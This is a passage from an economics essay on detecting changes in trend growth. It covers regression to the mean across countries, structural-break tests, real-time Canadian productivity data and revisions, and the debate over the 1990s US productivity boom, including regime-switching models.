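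This is regression to the mean. Countries with unusually fast growth tend to move back towards the average, as in

$$\hat g_{\text{next}}=\bar g+b\,(g_{\text{now}}-\bar g)$$

where $\bar g$ is average growth across countries and $b$ is the share of a country's lead that persists. Pritchett and Summers put $b$ at about 0.3 and average growth at about 2 percent. A country growing by 6 percent should then expect 3.2 percent in the next decade.

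Fluctuation around fixed trends could produce some of this, since temporary booms end. But if every country had a fixed trend, the correlation would be about the same however far apart the decades were. Instead it falls to between 0.08 and 0.28 when one decade separates them, and to 0.15 and −0.02 in the two cases where two decades do. This suggests that the trends change, consistent with the breaks that Jones and Olken found.

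Very fast growth usually ends in a large slowdown. Using the breaks found by Kar and colleagues, Pritchett and Summers list 28 episodes of growth above 6 percent a year. By 2010, 21 had ended, and only two of those, in South Korea and China, were followed by even faster growth. The median growth rate afterwards was 2.1 percent. The median episode lasted nine years, which understates the typical length because seven were still under way. There is some evidence that booms last longer than slumps. Between 1980 and 2011, about 44 percent of an above-average country's lead persisted, compared with 7 percent of a below-average country's shortfall.

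### Projections for China and India

Between 2000 and 2010, GDP per person grew by 9.7 percent a year in China and 6.0 percent in India. In 2013, many forecasters expected both countries to keep growing rapidly. Pritchett and Summers instead based their projections on how growth in one decade had related to growth in the next, with an allowance for poorer countries catching up. They projected growth of 5.0 percent a year for China in 2013–2023 and 3.3 percent in the following decade, and 4.2 and 3.9 percent for India.

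These projections imply average growth of about 4.7 percent in China and 4.2 percent in India over the 12 years to 2025. On official figures, actual growth was roughly 5.5 percent in China and 5 percent in India. The projection for China was less than a percentage point too low, while a forecast that past growth would continue would have been about 4 points too high. India's growth was about halfway between the projection and its past rate.

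A second version of the projection, based on 20-year periods, looks too pessimistic. It put average growth for 2013–2033 at 3.9 percent in China and 3.0 percent in India. Given growth in the first 12 years, to match those averages China would have to slow to about 1.5 percent a year for the remaining eight, and India would have to stop growing. Pritchett and Summers also thought a slowdown was more likely to be sudden and large than gradual, but China's was gradual apart from the pandemic years. Two countries are too few to show how well the method works, but China's slowdown is what regression to the mean would predict.

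### Do these base rates apply at the technological frontier?

The base rates come mainly from countries that could grow faster by adopting methods already in use elsewhere. Jones and Olken estimate that faster growth in capital explains only 7 percent of the average upward break. Trade rose sharply relative to GDP, and they suggest this reflects labour and capital moving to more productive uses. An economy that already uses the most advanced methods has fewer such gains available.

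Accelerations were less common in rich countries. Hausmann and colleagues found that 3.4 percent of the poorest quarter of countries began one in an average year, compared with 2.0 percent of the richest quarter. Even 2.0 percent is probably too high for countries at the frontier, because many of the rich countries were still catching up with the United States in the 1950s and 1960s.

The United States appears once on their list. Its growth rose from 0.9 to 3.9 percent in 1961 and stayed above 2 percent in the following decade, so the episode counts as sustained. But it was probably a fluctuation, although it more than quadrupled measured growth over eight years. The slow period before it included two recessions, long-run American growth stayed close to its old trend, and American growth has no break under the rules of Kar and colleagues.

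Growth at the frontier is also much steadier. In the data used by Jones and Olken, American GDP per person grew by an average of 3.3 percent a year in its best decade and 1.0 percent in its worst. Nearly every other country had both a faster best decade and a slower worst decade. A rise of 1.5 percentage points would be ordinary in a volatile poor country but would cover most of the American range. Even so, if American growth doubled from 1.5 percent in one decade to 3 percent in the next, both decades would fall within that range.

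This steadiness can make growth look more predictable than it is. Pritchett and Summers extrapolate Denmark's growth before the First World War to 2010 and come within 1 percent of its actual income. They explain that Denmark's growth rate was close to the world average, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave the same forecast. Yet the forecast missed the much faster growth between Denmark's two growth breaks, in 1939 and 1975.

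Regression to the mean also has little bearing on a technology that speeds up growth everywhere, because it describes countries' growth relative to one another. If growth rose by 1.5 percentage points in every country, the correlations between decades would stay the same, but fast-growing countries would fall back towards an average 1.5 percentage points higher.

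## Canadian productivity and the time it takes to detect a doubling

Canada's economy is rich and fairly steady, so a change in its trend should be easier to see than in a volatile poor country. But anyone judging whether growth has just changed has only a few years of new data, which statistical offices will later revise. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) recreates that situation using each edition, or vintage, of the data on output per worker published quarterly from 1976 to 2009. Van Norden ran break tests on every vintage from 1990 onwards to find out what an observer could have concluded at the time.

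### From one known date to every possible date

Gregory Chow's test of 1960 is for a break at a date chosen in advance. In the form given by Zivot (2003), in *Lectures on Structural Change*, it measures how much better two averages fit the data than one. For a change in average growth, the statistic is

$$F(m)=\frac{S-(S_1+S_2)}{(S_1+S_2)/(n-2)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of growth rates and $m$ is the position of the last one before the supposed break. $S$ is the sum of squared deviations from a single average, while $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the same sums for the periods before and after the break, using each period's own average.

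In the earlier example, growth averages 1.5 percent for 15 years and then 3 percent for six. A single average gives $S=52.4$ and two averages give $S_1+S_2=42.8$, so $F$ is 4.3. This is the square of 2.07, the ratio in the earlier table, and it just exceeds the large-sample threshold of 3.84.

When the date is unknown, analysts search over all candidate dates and keep the largest statistic. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out the theory for this test:

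$$\sup F=\max_{\pi n\,\le\, m\,\le\,(1-\pi)n}F(m)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of the sample left out at each end. The threshold has to rise because the search makes a large value more likely by chance. Andrews (2003), in a correction of the same title, recalculated the thresholds. For a change in one quantity, at the 5 percent level, they are:

| Dates searched | Threshold for the statistic | Gap ÷ standard error |
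|---|---|---|
| One date, known in advance | 3.84 | 1.96 |
| Middle 70 percent of the sample | 8.68 | 2.95 |
| Middle 90 percent of the sample | 9.71 | 3.12 |

In the worked example, searching the middle 70 percent lengthens the wait from six years to 21.

The threshold rises as the search moves closer to the ends. In a large sample with no break, the statistic at a fraction $\lambda$ of the way through behaves like

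$$\frac{B(\lambda)^2}{\lambda(1-\lambda)}$$

where $B$ is a random path that starts and finishes at zero. The denominator shrinks towards zero at both ends, so a few unusual quarters there can produce a very large value. In theory, a search over the whole sample would need an infinite threshold.

This is one reason analysts usually exclude the first and last 15 percent of the sample. Van Norden simulated 10,000 series with no break, modelled on about 55 years of monthly American manufacturing data. At the 5 percent level, the test gave a false alarm in 5.9 percent of them with that exclusion, and in 8.6 percent with only 5 percent excluded at each end. With just ten years of monthly data, the false alarm rate was about 9 percent even with 20 percent excluded at each end. An analyst therefore can't reliably test more recent dates by using a shorter sample. For Canadian data from 1976 to 2009,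 the usual 15 percent rule means that the test can't look for a break in the last five years.

### Several breaks

Bai and Perron (1995), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, extended the method to several breaks. Each regime has its own average growth rate $\bar g_j$, and the estimated break dates are those that make the total of squared deviations as small as possible:

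$$\min_{T_1<\dots<T_m}\;\sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\;\sum_{t=T_{j-1}+1}^{T_j}(g_t-\bar g_j)^2$$

With 200 quarters and three breaks, there are about 1.3 million combinations of break dates. But there are only about 20,000 stretches of consecutive quarters, so a computer can calculate the sum of squared residuals for each stretch once and then find the best way to join them. To choose the number of breaks, the analyst tests one break against two, then two against three, until an extra break is no longer significant.

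In *International Evidence on Time-Variation in Trend Labor Productivity Growth*, Wegmüller (2016) applied this method to Canadian output per hour from 1960 to 2013 and found a single break in early 1973, when average growth fell from 3.0 to 1.14 percent a year. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from 1972 to 1986.

Break tests often fail to detect a trend that drifts gradually, so Wegmüller also fitted a model in which the trend can move slightly every quarter. For Canada, the best estimate was no drift. The break test had found a slowdown that more than halved growth, so the two standard methods disagree even with more than 50 years of data.

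### Testing the latest quarters

To test for a change that has only just happened, Andrews (2003), in *End‐of‐Sample Instability Tests*, developed a method that can work with a single new observation. If only average growth can change, the statistic for the latest $k$ quarters is

$$\psi=\frac{\left(\sum_{t=n-k+1}^{n}e_t\right)^2}{k\,\sigma^2}$$

where $e_t$ is growth minus its full-sample average and $\sigma^2$ is the usual variance. The statistic is large when the latest quarters mostly deviate in the same direction. To judge whether it is unusually large, the analyst calculates it for every earlier stretch of $k$ quarters. In the version Hansen describes, the p-value is the share of stretches with a statistic at least as large as the latest one.

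This test is close to the ranking rule for record decades and, unlike Chow's own test for short recent periods, doesn't require growth to follow a bell curve. But like the ranking rule, it assumes that the past is comparable with the present. It also becomes less accurate as the recent period gets longer, because fewer separate stretches remain for comparison. In van Norden's simulations at the 5 percent level, the false alarm rate was 5.1 percent in tests for a break two quarters before the end of the data and 9.0 percent in tests for one 32 quarters before.

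A change in volatility can also distort the test. The standard deviation of quarterly Canadian productivity growth, at an annual rate, fell from 3.6 to 1.7 percentage points in the late 1980s. Van Norden dates the change to the second quarter of 1987, and Wegmüller estimates the same quarter from longer data. A lasting rise of 1.4 points is large relative to the volatility after 1987, but it is easy to miss in a comparison with the more volatile years before. If volatility had risen instead, ordinary swings could have looked like a break. Van Norden therefore rescaled growth after 1987 to match the earlier volatility, assuming that an observer in 1990 would already have noticed the drop in volatility.

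The search over all dates has a similar problem. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when volatility changes or the series is highly persistent, and proposed simulating new thresholds for each dataset.

### What an observer in Canada would have concluded

For each vintage, van Norden tested every date in the latest 15 percent of the sample. The model allows a change in average growth and in how strongly one quarter's growth carries over into the next. Few tests gave significant results, and most of those that did used vintages published during recessions, in early 1991, 2001 and late 2008. This suggests that the tests often detected a cyclical fall rather than a change of trend. The evidence from 2001 disappeared at the start of 2002, and evidence that appeared in 2006 was gone within a year.

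Evidence of a break in the first half of 1999 lasted longer. It was strong in successive data vintages until May 2002, when a benchmark revision, which changes the methods and sources behind many years of figures, removed all of it. Evidence of a slowdown at the end of 2005 was more durable and still appeared in most vintages up to 2009.

Van Norden repeated the tests with the 2009 figures, cut off at each earlier date, to separate the effect of revisions from that of additional quarters. Revisions explained why the evidence vanished after 2001 and 2006. More often, especially in the 1990s, they created evidence of a break where the original figures showed none. They mostly affected conclusions about events several years earlier, so waiting a quarter or two for revised figures would not have solved the problem.

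Better data alone would not have solved the problem either. The revised figures give more evidence of breaks around 1990 and 1994, but both times productivity had only stalled and soon began growing again. Van Norden suspects these were false alarms.

### How large the revisions are

The next table compares growth in output per worker as first published with its later revision, measured as the difference between the first published figure and the 2009 vintage. All figures are in percentage points a year.

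| Growth measured over | Average as first published | Standard deviation as first published | Average revision | Standard deviation of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.81 | 2.00 | −0.19 | 2.00 |
| One year | 0.78 | 1.10 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Two years | 0.79 | 0.81 | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| Four years | 0.78 | 0.62 | −0.27 | 0.41 |

Revisions to quarterly growth vary as much as growth itself. Revisions to four-year growth are smaller, but their standard deviation is still about half the average growth rate. If four-year growth appears to rise from 0.8 to 1.6 percent, later revisions could therefore erase half of the increase. First-published figures were also too high on average.

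Jacobs and van Norden (2016), in *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?*, give two reasons for such large revisions. The first is that inputs usually rise with output, so productivity growth varies less than output growth, and the same measurement error is larger relative to productivity growth. Suppose output grows by 3 percent and employment by 2 percent, so productivity grows by about 1 percent. A revision that lowers output growth by 0.3 points removes a tenth of output growth but almost a third of productivity growth. The second reason is that revisions to output and inputs aren't correlated closely enough to cancel out. Canada revises the two on different schedules. The annual revision usually covers the last three years for employment and the last four for output, with larger revisions to both at longer intervals.

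Data on later growth can be even more informative than revisions. In *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) measured both effects in American data. They set the initial uncertainty about next year's trend in output per hour, measured as a variance, to 100. It falls to 67 once all the published and revised figures for that year are available, and to 26 after another 12 years of data. Their real-time estimates of the trend also tended to lag behind its turning points.

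### How long it takes to detect a doubling

Van Norden also simulated economies in which trend growth changed. A lasting change of 0.7 percentage points was detectable within five years about half the time. A change of 1.4 points was detectable within two years slightly more than half the time.

The appendix shows that growth starts at 1.4 percent in these simulations, so a rise of 1.4 points is a doubling and a rise of 0.7 points is an increase of one half. At the 5 percent significance level, the chance of detecting the doubling reaches 50 percent after about six quarters and roughly 90 percent after five years. If growth triples, the chance of detecting the change reaches 50 percent in less than a year.

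But first-published growth averaged only about 0.8 percent, a difference Van Norden attributes to the sample period. From that starting point, a doubling would add 0.8 percentage points, while an increase of 1.4 points would nearly triple growth. The time needed to detect a change depends on the number of points gained relative to the noise, so a doubling would take longer to detect than a 1.4-point increase.

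A simple approximation gives similar results to the simulations. If the old trend is known and quarters are independent, average growth over $k$ quarters has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. The chance of detecting a rise of $\Delta$ points reaches one half when $\Delta$ is 1.96 times that standard error, so

$$k\approx\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For an 80 percent chance, 2.80 replaces 1.96. With $\sigma=1.7$, the calmer volatility after 1987, the waits are:

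| Change in trend growth | Rise (points) | Years to a 50% chance of detection | Years to an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2.8 percent | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 1.4 to 2.1 percent | 0.7 | 5.7 | 11.6 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 percent | 0.8 | 4.3 | 8.9 |

Halving the size of the rise or doubling the noise makes detection take four times as long. With pre-1987 volatility, it would take more than six years to have even a 50 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 1.4 percent.

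Real observers would probably have to wait longer than this. Van Norden's simulations always test the correct date, and neither the simulations nor the approximation accounts for data revisions. Over four years, noise gives average growth a standard error of about 0.43 percentage points, almost the same as the typical revision of 0.41. If the noise and the revisions are unrelated, the combined standard error is 0.59. A rise from 0.8 to 1.6 percent would then equal about 1.4 standard errors after four years, instead of 1.9.

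### Testing again every quarter

Anyone watching for a new growth era will probably repeat the test whenever new figures arrive. If the trend never changes, 14 independent tests at the 5 percent level have about a 51 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Successive tests share most of their data, so the chance grows more slowly than this. But the shared data also means that false alarms tend to come in runs, which look like repeated confirmation.

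In a lecture slide example, Hansen applied the end-of-sample test to the last three years of US GDP data, using forecasts at eight horizons. One p-value was 0.02, which would look significant on its own. The other seven were between 0.08 and 0.95, and a weighted version of the test gave 0.29 at the horizon where the original gave 0.02. From these results, Hansen concluded that the evidence did not suggest a break.

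Van Norden reduced the problem by keeping only the largest end-of-sample statistic for each vintage and raising the threshold to allow for that search. Significant evidence then remained only in vintages from early 2001, which pointed to a break in 1997, and from late 2008, which pointed to a break in 2008. The 1997 evidence lasted just two quarters because the break date then fell outside the latest 15 percent of the sample. Tests covering the middle of the sample later gave some support for a slight slowdown around 1997, and van Norden accepts that one probably occurred. Wegmüller's longer series of output per hour has no break at that time.

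This correction accounts for the search within each vintage, but not for repeating it across 78 vintages. At the 5 percent level, about four of the 78 tests would give a false alarm by chance, so two brief episodes are weak evidence. An observer who plans to test every quarter for ten years could divide the 5 percent by 40, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5 percent. Under the approximation above, it would then take 3.8 years, rather than 1.4, to have an even chance of detecting a doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 percent. Because the tests overlap, this adjustment is stricter than necessary, and a better-designed rule would detect the doubling somewhat sooner.

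## American productivity from 1947 to 2005 and the computer boom

Van Norden measured detection times in economies he had simulated. The United States had a real near-doubling in the mid-1990s, as computers and the internet spread, and economists argued about it while it was happening. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?*, a commentary from one of the regional banks of the US central bank, gives average growth in output per hour outside farming:

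| Period | Labour productivity growth (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1947–1972 | 2.9 |
| 1973–1996 | 1.5 |
| The following ten years | 2.9 |
| The 15 years to 2022 | 1.6 |

The rise in productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.9 percent was large compared with the previous quarter-century, but it only returned growth to its rate in the 1950s and 1960s. Even if the trend had shifted, the new rate was well within the historical range.

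Noise in the data made the shift hard to confirm. Annualised growth was above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of quarters between 1947 and 2006. Its standard deviation was about 3.0 points from 1974 to 1995 and 2.5 points from 1996 to 2002. If quarters are independent, a rise of 1.4 points takes about four years to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance when the date of the shift is known in advance. It takes about 12 years, longer than the boom lasted, when the date has to be found from the data. Later figures put growth in the first eight years of the boom at 3.2 percent, and at that pace it would take about seven years to detect the shift without knowing its date.

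### Break tests and a return to the old rate

A return to an earlier rate is especially hard to find with a test that allows only one break. Using the averages in the table and data ending in 2004, a split at 1973 gives growth of 2.9 percent before and about 1.85 percent after, because the later period includes eight fast years. A split at 1997 gives 2.2 percent before and 2.9 percent after. Neither split shows the full change of 1.4 points.

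Fernald (2007), in *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and Contractionary Technology Improvements*, tested for breaks in productivity growth using data on American private business from 1950 to 2004. He could not reject constant growth in favour of one break. When he allowed two breaks, he could reject constant growth at the 5 percent level, with a slowdown after early 1973 and a speedup after early 1997.

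Other researchers disagree about the date, and some find no break in the 1990s. Hansen's 2001 article used monthly data on durable-goods manufacturing, which includes computer makers. Van Norden reports that Hansen found breaks around 1994 in some series and 1997 in others, but none in the early 1970s. Van Norden's review also covers Maury and Pluyaud (2004) and Erber and Fritsche (2005). *Recent Trends and Structural Breaks in US and EU15 Labour Productivity Growth*, an OECD working paper, tested for breaks in data from 1970 onwards and extended the data with scenarios for future growth.

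| Study | Data end | Break in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen, durable manufacturing | 2001 | About 1994 or 1997 |
| Maury and Pluyaud, output per hour | 2002 | 1995, with weak evidence |
| Maury and Pluyaud, output per person | 2002 | None |
| Erber and Fritsche | 2003 | 1994 and 1998 |
| Fernald, private business | 2004 | 1997 |
| OECD working paper | 2007 | Only if growth is fast in later years |
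| Wegmüller, output per hour | 2013 | None |

The earliest results are the least certain because their break dates are close to the end of the data, where van Norden considers the method unreliable. Adding more years of data did not resolve the question, because growth slowed again. Wegmüller, whose data run to 2013, found no break at any date since 1960, including 1973. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* found the break in the early 1970s but no second one.

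### A drifting trend or rare jumps

One explanation for these conflicting results is that trend growth changes gradually. Benati (2007), in *Drift and breaks in labor productivity*, favours this view. Wegmüller reports that Benati tested 12 American series and found a break only in manufacturing. Benati then used the drifting-trend model that Wegmüller later applied to Canada. In simplified form, it is

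$$g_t=\mu_t+e_t,\qquad \mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\eta_t$$

where $g_t$ is measured growth, $\mu_t$ is trend growth, $e_t$ is noise and $\eta_t$ is the small change in the trend.

The difficulty is estimating how much the trend drifts. The standard method often gives an estimate of exactly zero when the true drift is small. Benati's method instead simulates series with many different amounts of drift and runs a break test on each. The estimate is the amount of drift at which the median simulated test result matches the result from the actual data.

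Benati's estimates for the United States show the familiar pattern of fast, then slow, then fast growth. But van Norden points out that the 90 percent interval for the trend at the end of the sample is 1.6 percentage points wide, slightly more than the difference between the fast and slow periods. The intervals overlap so much that a single constant rate would fit inside all of them. In Wegmüller's later data, the 1990s acceleration looks mild and temporary, and trend growth falls to 1.6 percent by the end of 2013.

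French (2001), in *Estimating changes in trend growth of total factor productivity*, reached the opposite conclusion, that changes in the trend of total factor productivity (TFP) are rare and large. French, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, first fitted a drifting trend to quarterly TFP data up to 1999. If the trend drifted in small random steps, the estimated steps should follow a bell curve. Instead, two consecutive steps in early 1973 were 2.7 and 2.6 standard deviations from zero, which would be extremely unusual in a series of 157 quarters. Once he allowed for a single break in 1973, the estimated drift almost vanished.

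Even so, he couldn't confirm that the trend had changed in the 1990s. When he added a second break in 1995, the estimated rise in TFP growth was economically large but statistically insignificant. French's evidence for rare jumps therefore rests on one event. It also doesn't directly contradict Benati, because labour productivity also depends on how much capital each worker has, which can change gradually.

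### A model with two growth rates

If the growth rate rarely jumps, an analyst can assume only a few possible growth rates and estimate which one applies now. James Hamilton introduced this kind of regime-switching model to economics in the late 1980s. Kahn and Rich, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, applied it to American productivity in *Tracking the New Economy* (2003).

Their model divides the logarithm of each data series, $Q_{it}$, into three parts:

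$$Q_{it}=\gamma_i X_t+\lambda_i x_t+z_{it}$$

Here $X_t$ is a trend that several series share, $x_t$ is the business cycle and $z_{it}$ is noise specific to one series. The parameters $\gamma_i$ and $\lambda_i$ measure how strongly each series follows the trend and the cycle. The trend grows at one of two average rates, estimated from the data as 2.9 and 1.3 percent a year in the 2006 version.

Each quarter, the economy has a small chance of switching from one rate to the other. In their October 2003 revision, Kahn and Rich estimated that the fast regime lasts 25 years on average and the slow one 17.9 years. These figures imply a 1 percent chance per quarter of leaving the fast regime and a 1.4 percent chance of leaving the slow one. But the data contained only one clear switch in each direction, so these probabilities were based on little evidence.

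The model then updates the probability of the fast regime in two steps. Call last quarter's probability $\pi_{t-1}$. The first step allows for a possible switch:

$$\pi^{*}_t=0.99\,\pi_{t-1}+0.014\,(1-\pi_{t-1})$$

The second compares how well the two rates explain the new growth figure:

$$\pi_t=\frac{\pi^{*}_t\,f_H(g_t)}{\pi^{*}_t\,f_H(g_t)+(1-\pi^{*}_t)\,f_L(g_t)}$$

where $f_H(g_t)$ and $f_L(g_t)$ are the probability densities of the observed growth under the fast and slow rates.

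A simplified example with one series shows how slowly this works. Suppose quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 3 points and the probability of fast growth is 30 percent. A quarter of 5 percent growth raises that probability to 43 percent, and a quarter of zero growth then lowers it to 34 percent. If the probability instead starts at 5 percent and growth is exactly 2.9 percent every quarter, the probability takes 14 quarters to pass one half. With noise of 2 points, it takes eight quarters.

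### Adding wages and consumption

Kahn and Rich reduced the noise by adding series that should have the same trend as productivity. In the standard growth model, employers pay workers according to what an extra hour of work produces, so hourly pay rises with output per hour in the long run. Consumption per hour worked should rise at the same rate. People tend to spend more now if they expect their incomes to keep growing faster, and to save more of a gain they expect to be temporary. Higher pay and spending are therefore evidence that a rise in productivity will last.

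The fourth series, hours worked with its own trend removed, helps identify the business cycle. Kahn and Rich left out capital because theory suggests that its level relative to output changes when the growth rate does. They tried adding share prices, but these were so volatile that they made the results less clear.

With only productivity and hours, the probability of fast growth was still about 50 percent in 2002, after six years of boom. Adding pay and consumption raised it to 97 percent. Adding either one alone had a large effect, and adding both had only a slightly larger one.

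There are reasons to be cautious about the higher figure. Statistical tests supported the assumption that the three series respond equally to the common trend, but another rejected the exact long-run relationship the theory predicts between them. The full model also forecast productivity only slightly better than the smaller one. Its typical error for the next quarter was 2.97 points, compared with 3.02 for the smaller model, and their errors a year ahead were almost identical.

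The result also depends on dividing by hours instead of population. When Kahn and Rich used output, pay and consumption per person, the two estimated growth rates were identical, leaving no separate regimes. Hours worked per person fell by about 15 percent between the end of the Second World War and the early 1960s, then rose by about 20 percent by 2002. The fall slowed growth in output per person while productivity was growing quickly, and most of the rise added to it while productivity was growing slowly. This helps explain why Jones found such steady growth in GDP per person while productivity growth changed so much.

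### How quickly the model detected the boom

Different versions of the study claim very different detection times, largely because they measure different things.

| Claimed delay | Version | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | October 2003 | How much later the probability passes 50 percent without hindsight than with it |
| About six quarters | 2007 journal article, as van Norden reports it | Time from the shift in 1997 to its detection |
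| Two years | January 2003 and 2006 | Time from the shift to a conclusive signal |

The one-quarter delay is measured from the second quarter of 1998, when the model's probability of fast growth first exceeds one half with hindsight from 2002. Using only data up to that quarter, the probability is 45 percent, and it passes one half with the next quarter's data. But productivity leads the other series by about three quarters, so Kahn and Rich date its own acceleration to the third quarter of 1997. Measured from then, the delay is about a year. The probability first passes 90 percent with data up to early 1999.

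Both 2003 versions use revised figures, and growth rates and switching probabilities estimated from the whole period, including the boom, none of which an analyst had in 1998. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), therefore repeated the test with the data available each August. The probability of fast growth rose noticeably in the 1998 data, and by August 1999 the results were almost the same as those obtained with hindsight. They conclude that the model could have given a first sign within a year and a conclusive one within two. This test is fairer, although they had designed the model after the boom was well known.

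The model had also given false alarms. In the January 2003 version, the real-time probability of fast growth reached 72 percent in 1977, 82 percent in 1986 and 67 percent in 1992. Estimated with hindsight, all three probabilities were 10 percent or less. Most false alarms came during recoveries, when productivity usually grows quickly for a while. The model detected the 1990s boom quickly partly because it required less evidence than a strict break test, which also made false alarms more likely.

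### The slowdown that the model missed

In November 2006 the model's estimated probability of slow growth was below 5 percent, and Kahn and Rich concluded that trend growth was still close to 3 percent. The model had shown warning signs a year earlier because hourly pay was growing slowly, but statisticians then revised pay growth upward, and Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm". They considered it a success that the model had classified the weaker productivity growth of 2004 as temporary.

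*The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) dates the start of slow growth to 2004. If that is right, the warning in 2005 was correct, and the reassurance in 2006 came about two years into the slow regime. The model detected the change only in August 2007, mainly because statisticians had lowered their growth figures for the previous three years.

Its assessment kept changing after that:

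| Date of estimate | Quarter assessed | Probability of slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Early 2006 | Well under 10% |
| December 2008 | Early 2006 | Well over 95% |
| March 2010 | Early 2006 | Under 60% |
| June 2011 | Latest | About 40% |
| August 2011 | Latest | About 90% |

Van Norden reports the first three estimates, which are all for the same quarter. The probability of slow growth fell in early 2010, after a year in which productivity seemed to have grown by more than 6 percent. In August 2011 statisticians cut their estimates of growth over the previous three years by more than half a percentage point a year, and the probability of slow growth more than doubled. By then, the data showed average growth of 1.65 percent since 2004.

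A probability of 95 percent should be wrong about one time in 20. These swings suggest that the model's probabilities were much less reliable than that, because they were calculated as if the latest data and the estimated parameters were correct. The Cleveland Fed commentary, which Kahn and Rich co-wrote, dates the slowdown to about 2005 and says the model detected it within two years. Counting from 2004 makes the delay about three years.

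How a model treats the business cycle can change the dates even more. French first fitted a regime-switching model to TFP that allowed for recessions but not for the rapid growth that usually follows them, and it put the start of slow growth in 1984. When he also allowed for rapid recoveries, the start moved to 1974, close to the usual date. An analyst using the second version at the time would not have recognised the change until 1977, about three and a half years late by French's count.

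French's model showed almost no boom in the 1990s. Its estimate of trend TFP growth rose only from 1.01 percent at the start of 1995 to 1.11 percent at the end of 1999, because it attributed much of the earlier weakness to recessions. Four years later, in *A Nonlinear Look at Trend MFP Growth and the Business Cycle*, French (2005) combined regime switching with gradual changes in a new model and found slow growth from about 1973 to 1995 and faster growth afterwards.

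### Why two rates cannot reveal a third

In a model with two growth rates, the estimate of trend growth is an average of the two, weighted by probability:

$$\hat\mu_t=2.9\,\pi_t+1.3\,(1-\pi_t)$$

The model's estimate of trend growth can never be higher than 2.9 percent or lower than 1.3 percent. If the trend jumped to 5 percent, the probability of the fast regime would quickly approach 100 percent, but the model would put the trend at 2.9 percent and treat the remaining 2.1 points as temporary. A high probability therefore means that fast growth fits the data better than slow growth, but it doesn't show whether growth has returned to its 1960s rate or reached a rate the country has never had.

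Re-estimating the two rates would help only gradually. If ten years of 5 percent growth were added to the 34 earlier years that averaged 2.9 percent, the average for the fast regime would rise to only 3.4 percent. An analyst could add a third rate, but when the new era began, there would be no past data to estimate it from.

Van Norden makes a related criticism, that the model assumes any change after the slow 1970s and 1980s must be a return to the growth of the 1960s. This assumption helps explain why the model detected the 1990s boom so quickly. It only had to distinguish between two known rates, whereas a break test also has to estimate the new rate. The assumption was roughly right in the 1990s, so the model's success then is little evidence of how it would perform if growth reached a new high.

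### How economists came to accept the boom

Van Norden's review of what economists wrote at the time shows that their opinions changed slowly. In 1998 Robert Gordon, a leading historian of American productivity, wrote that productivity growth had not accelerated significantly in the 1990s. Kevin Stiroh, using data up to the third quarter of that year, thought it was too early to tell whether the long slowdown had ended. Alan Blinder and Janet Yellen, former Federal Reserve governors, later recalled that ordinary statistical tests in 1998 still indicated that the business cycle explained the faster growth.

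Professional forecasters hardly changed their estimates of long-run productivity growth until 1999, then raised them sharply in 2000. Rochelle Edge and colleagues found that revisions to the official data in 1998 and late 1999 were an important reason. Even the forecasters who reacted fastest were about two years behind the acceleration, which Kahn and Rich date to 1997.

By 2000 Gordon agreed that productivity had revived, but argued that the lasting part was confined to computer manufacturing. He attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle, which implied that growth would fall back in a recession. A recession came in 2001, but productivity kept growing quickly. In 2003 Gordon wrote that the new figures refuted his earlier position, although he thought it had been defensible on the data available at the time. He now saw a second acceleration in 2000–2003.

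The 2001 recession convinced many other economists that the boom was not purely cyclical, since a cyclical boom should have ended with it. But Ray Fair argued in 2004 that comparisons starting in late 1995 began at a low point in the cycle. After adjusting for that, he found very little improvement in productivity growth between 1995 and 1999. The recession was also poor evidence about how long the boom would last, because the slowdown began within a year or two of Gordon's change of mind.

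Policymakers acted before there was much statistical evidence. According to the Cleveland Fed commentary, the Federal Reserve held off raising interest rates in the 1990s despite strong growth because its members recognised the advances in technology. They used information outside the productivity figures, as someone today might use evidence about AI.

### The case that computers caused it

Growth accounting starts from the identity that links labour productivity growth to TFP, capital per hour and the skills of the workforce. To measure the effect of computers, economists separate them from other capital and separate the firms that make them from the rest of the economy:

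$$\text{productivity growth}\approx \omega_C k_C+\omega_O k_O+\omega_L q+s_C a_C+a_O$$

As before, $\omega$ is a share of costs. The first two terms cover computer capital and other capital per hour, which grow at rates $k_C$ and $k_O$, and the third covers the skills of the workforce. The fourth, $s_C a_C$, is TFP growth in making computers, weighted by the industry's size relative to the economy. The last, $a_O$, is the contribution of TFP growth everywhere else.

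Computers can raise productivity when firms buy more of them and when manufacturers get better at making them. If computer capital accounts for 5 percent of costs, and the growth of computer capital per hour worked rises from 12 to 20 percent a year, productivity growth rises by 0.4 percentage points. If computer makers account for 2 percent of output and their TFP growth rises from 10 to 20 percent a year, that adds another 0.2 points. As with cotton in Britain, a small industry needs extremely fast growth to have a visible effect on the total.

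The best-known calculation of this kind is in Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel's *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the roughly 1-percentage-point acceleration in productivity between the first and second halves of the 1990s to the use and production of information technology. Stiroh found that the gains had spread beyond computer makers to industries that invested in computers. In 2001 Martin Baily and Robert Lawrence also reported a substantial rise in TFP growth outside the computer sector, contrary to Gordon's view at the time.

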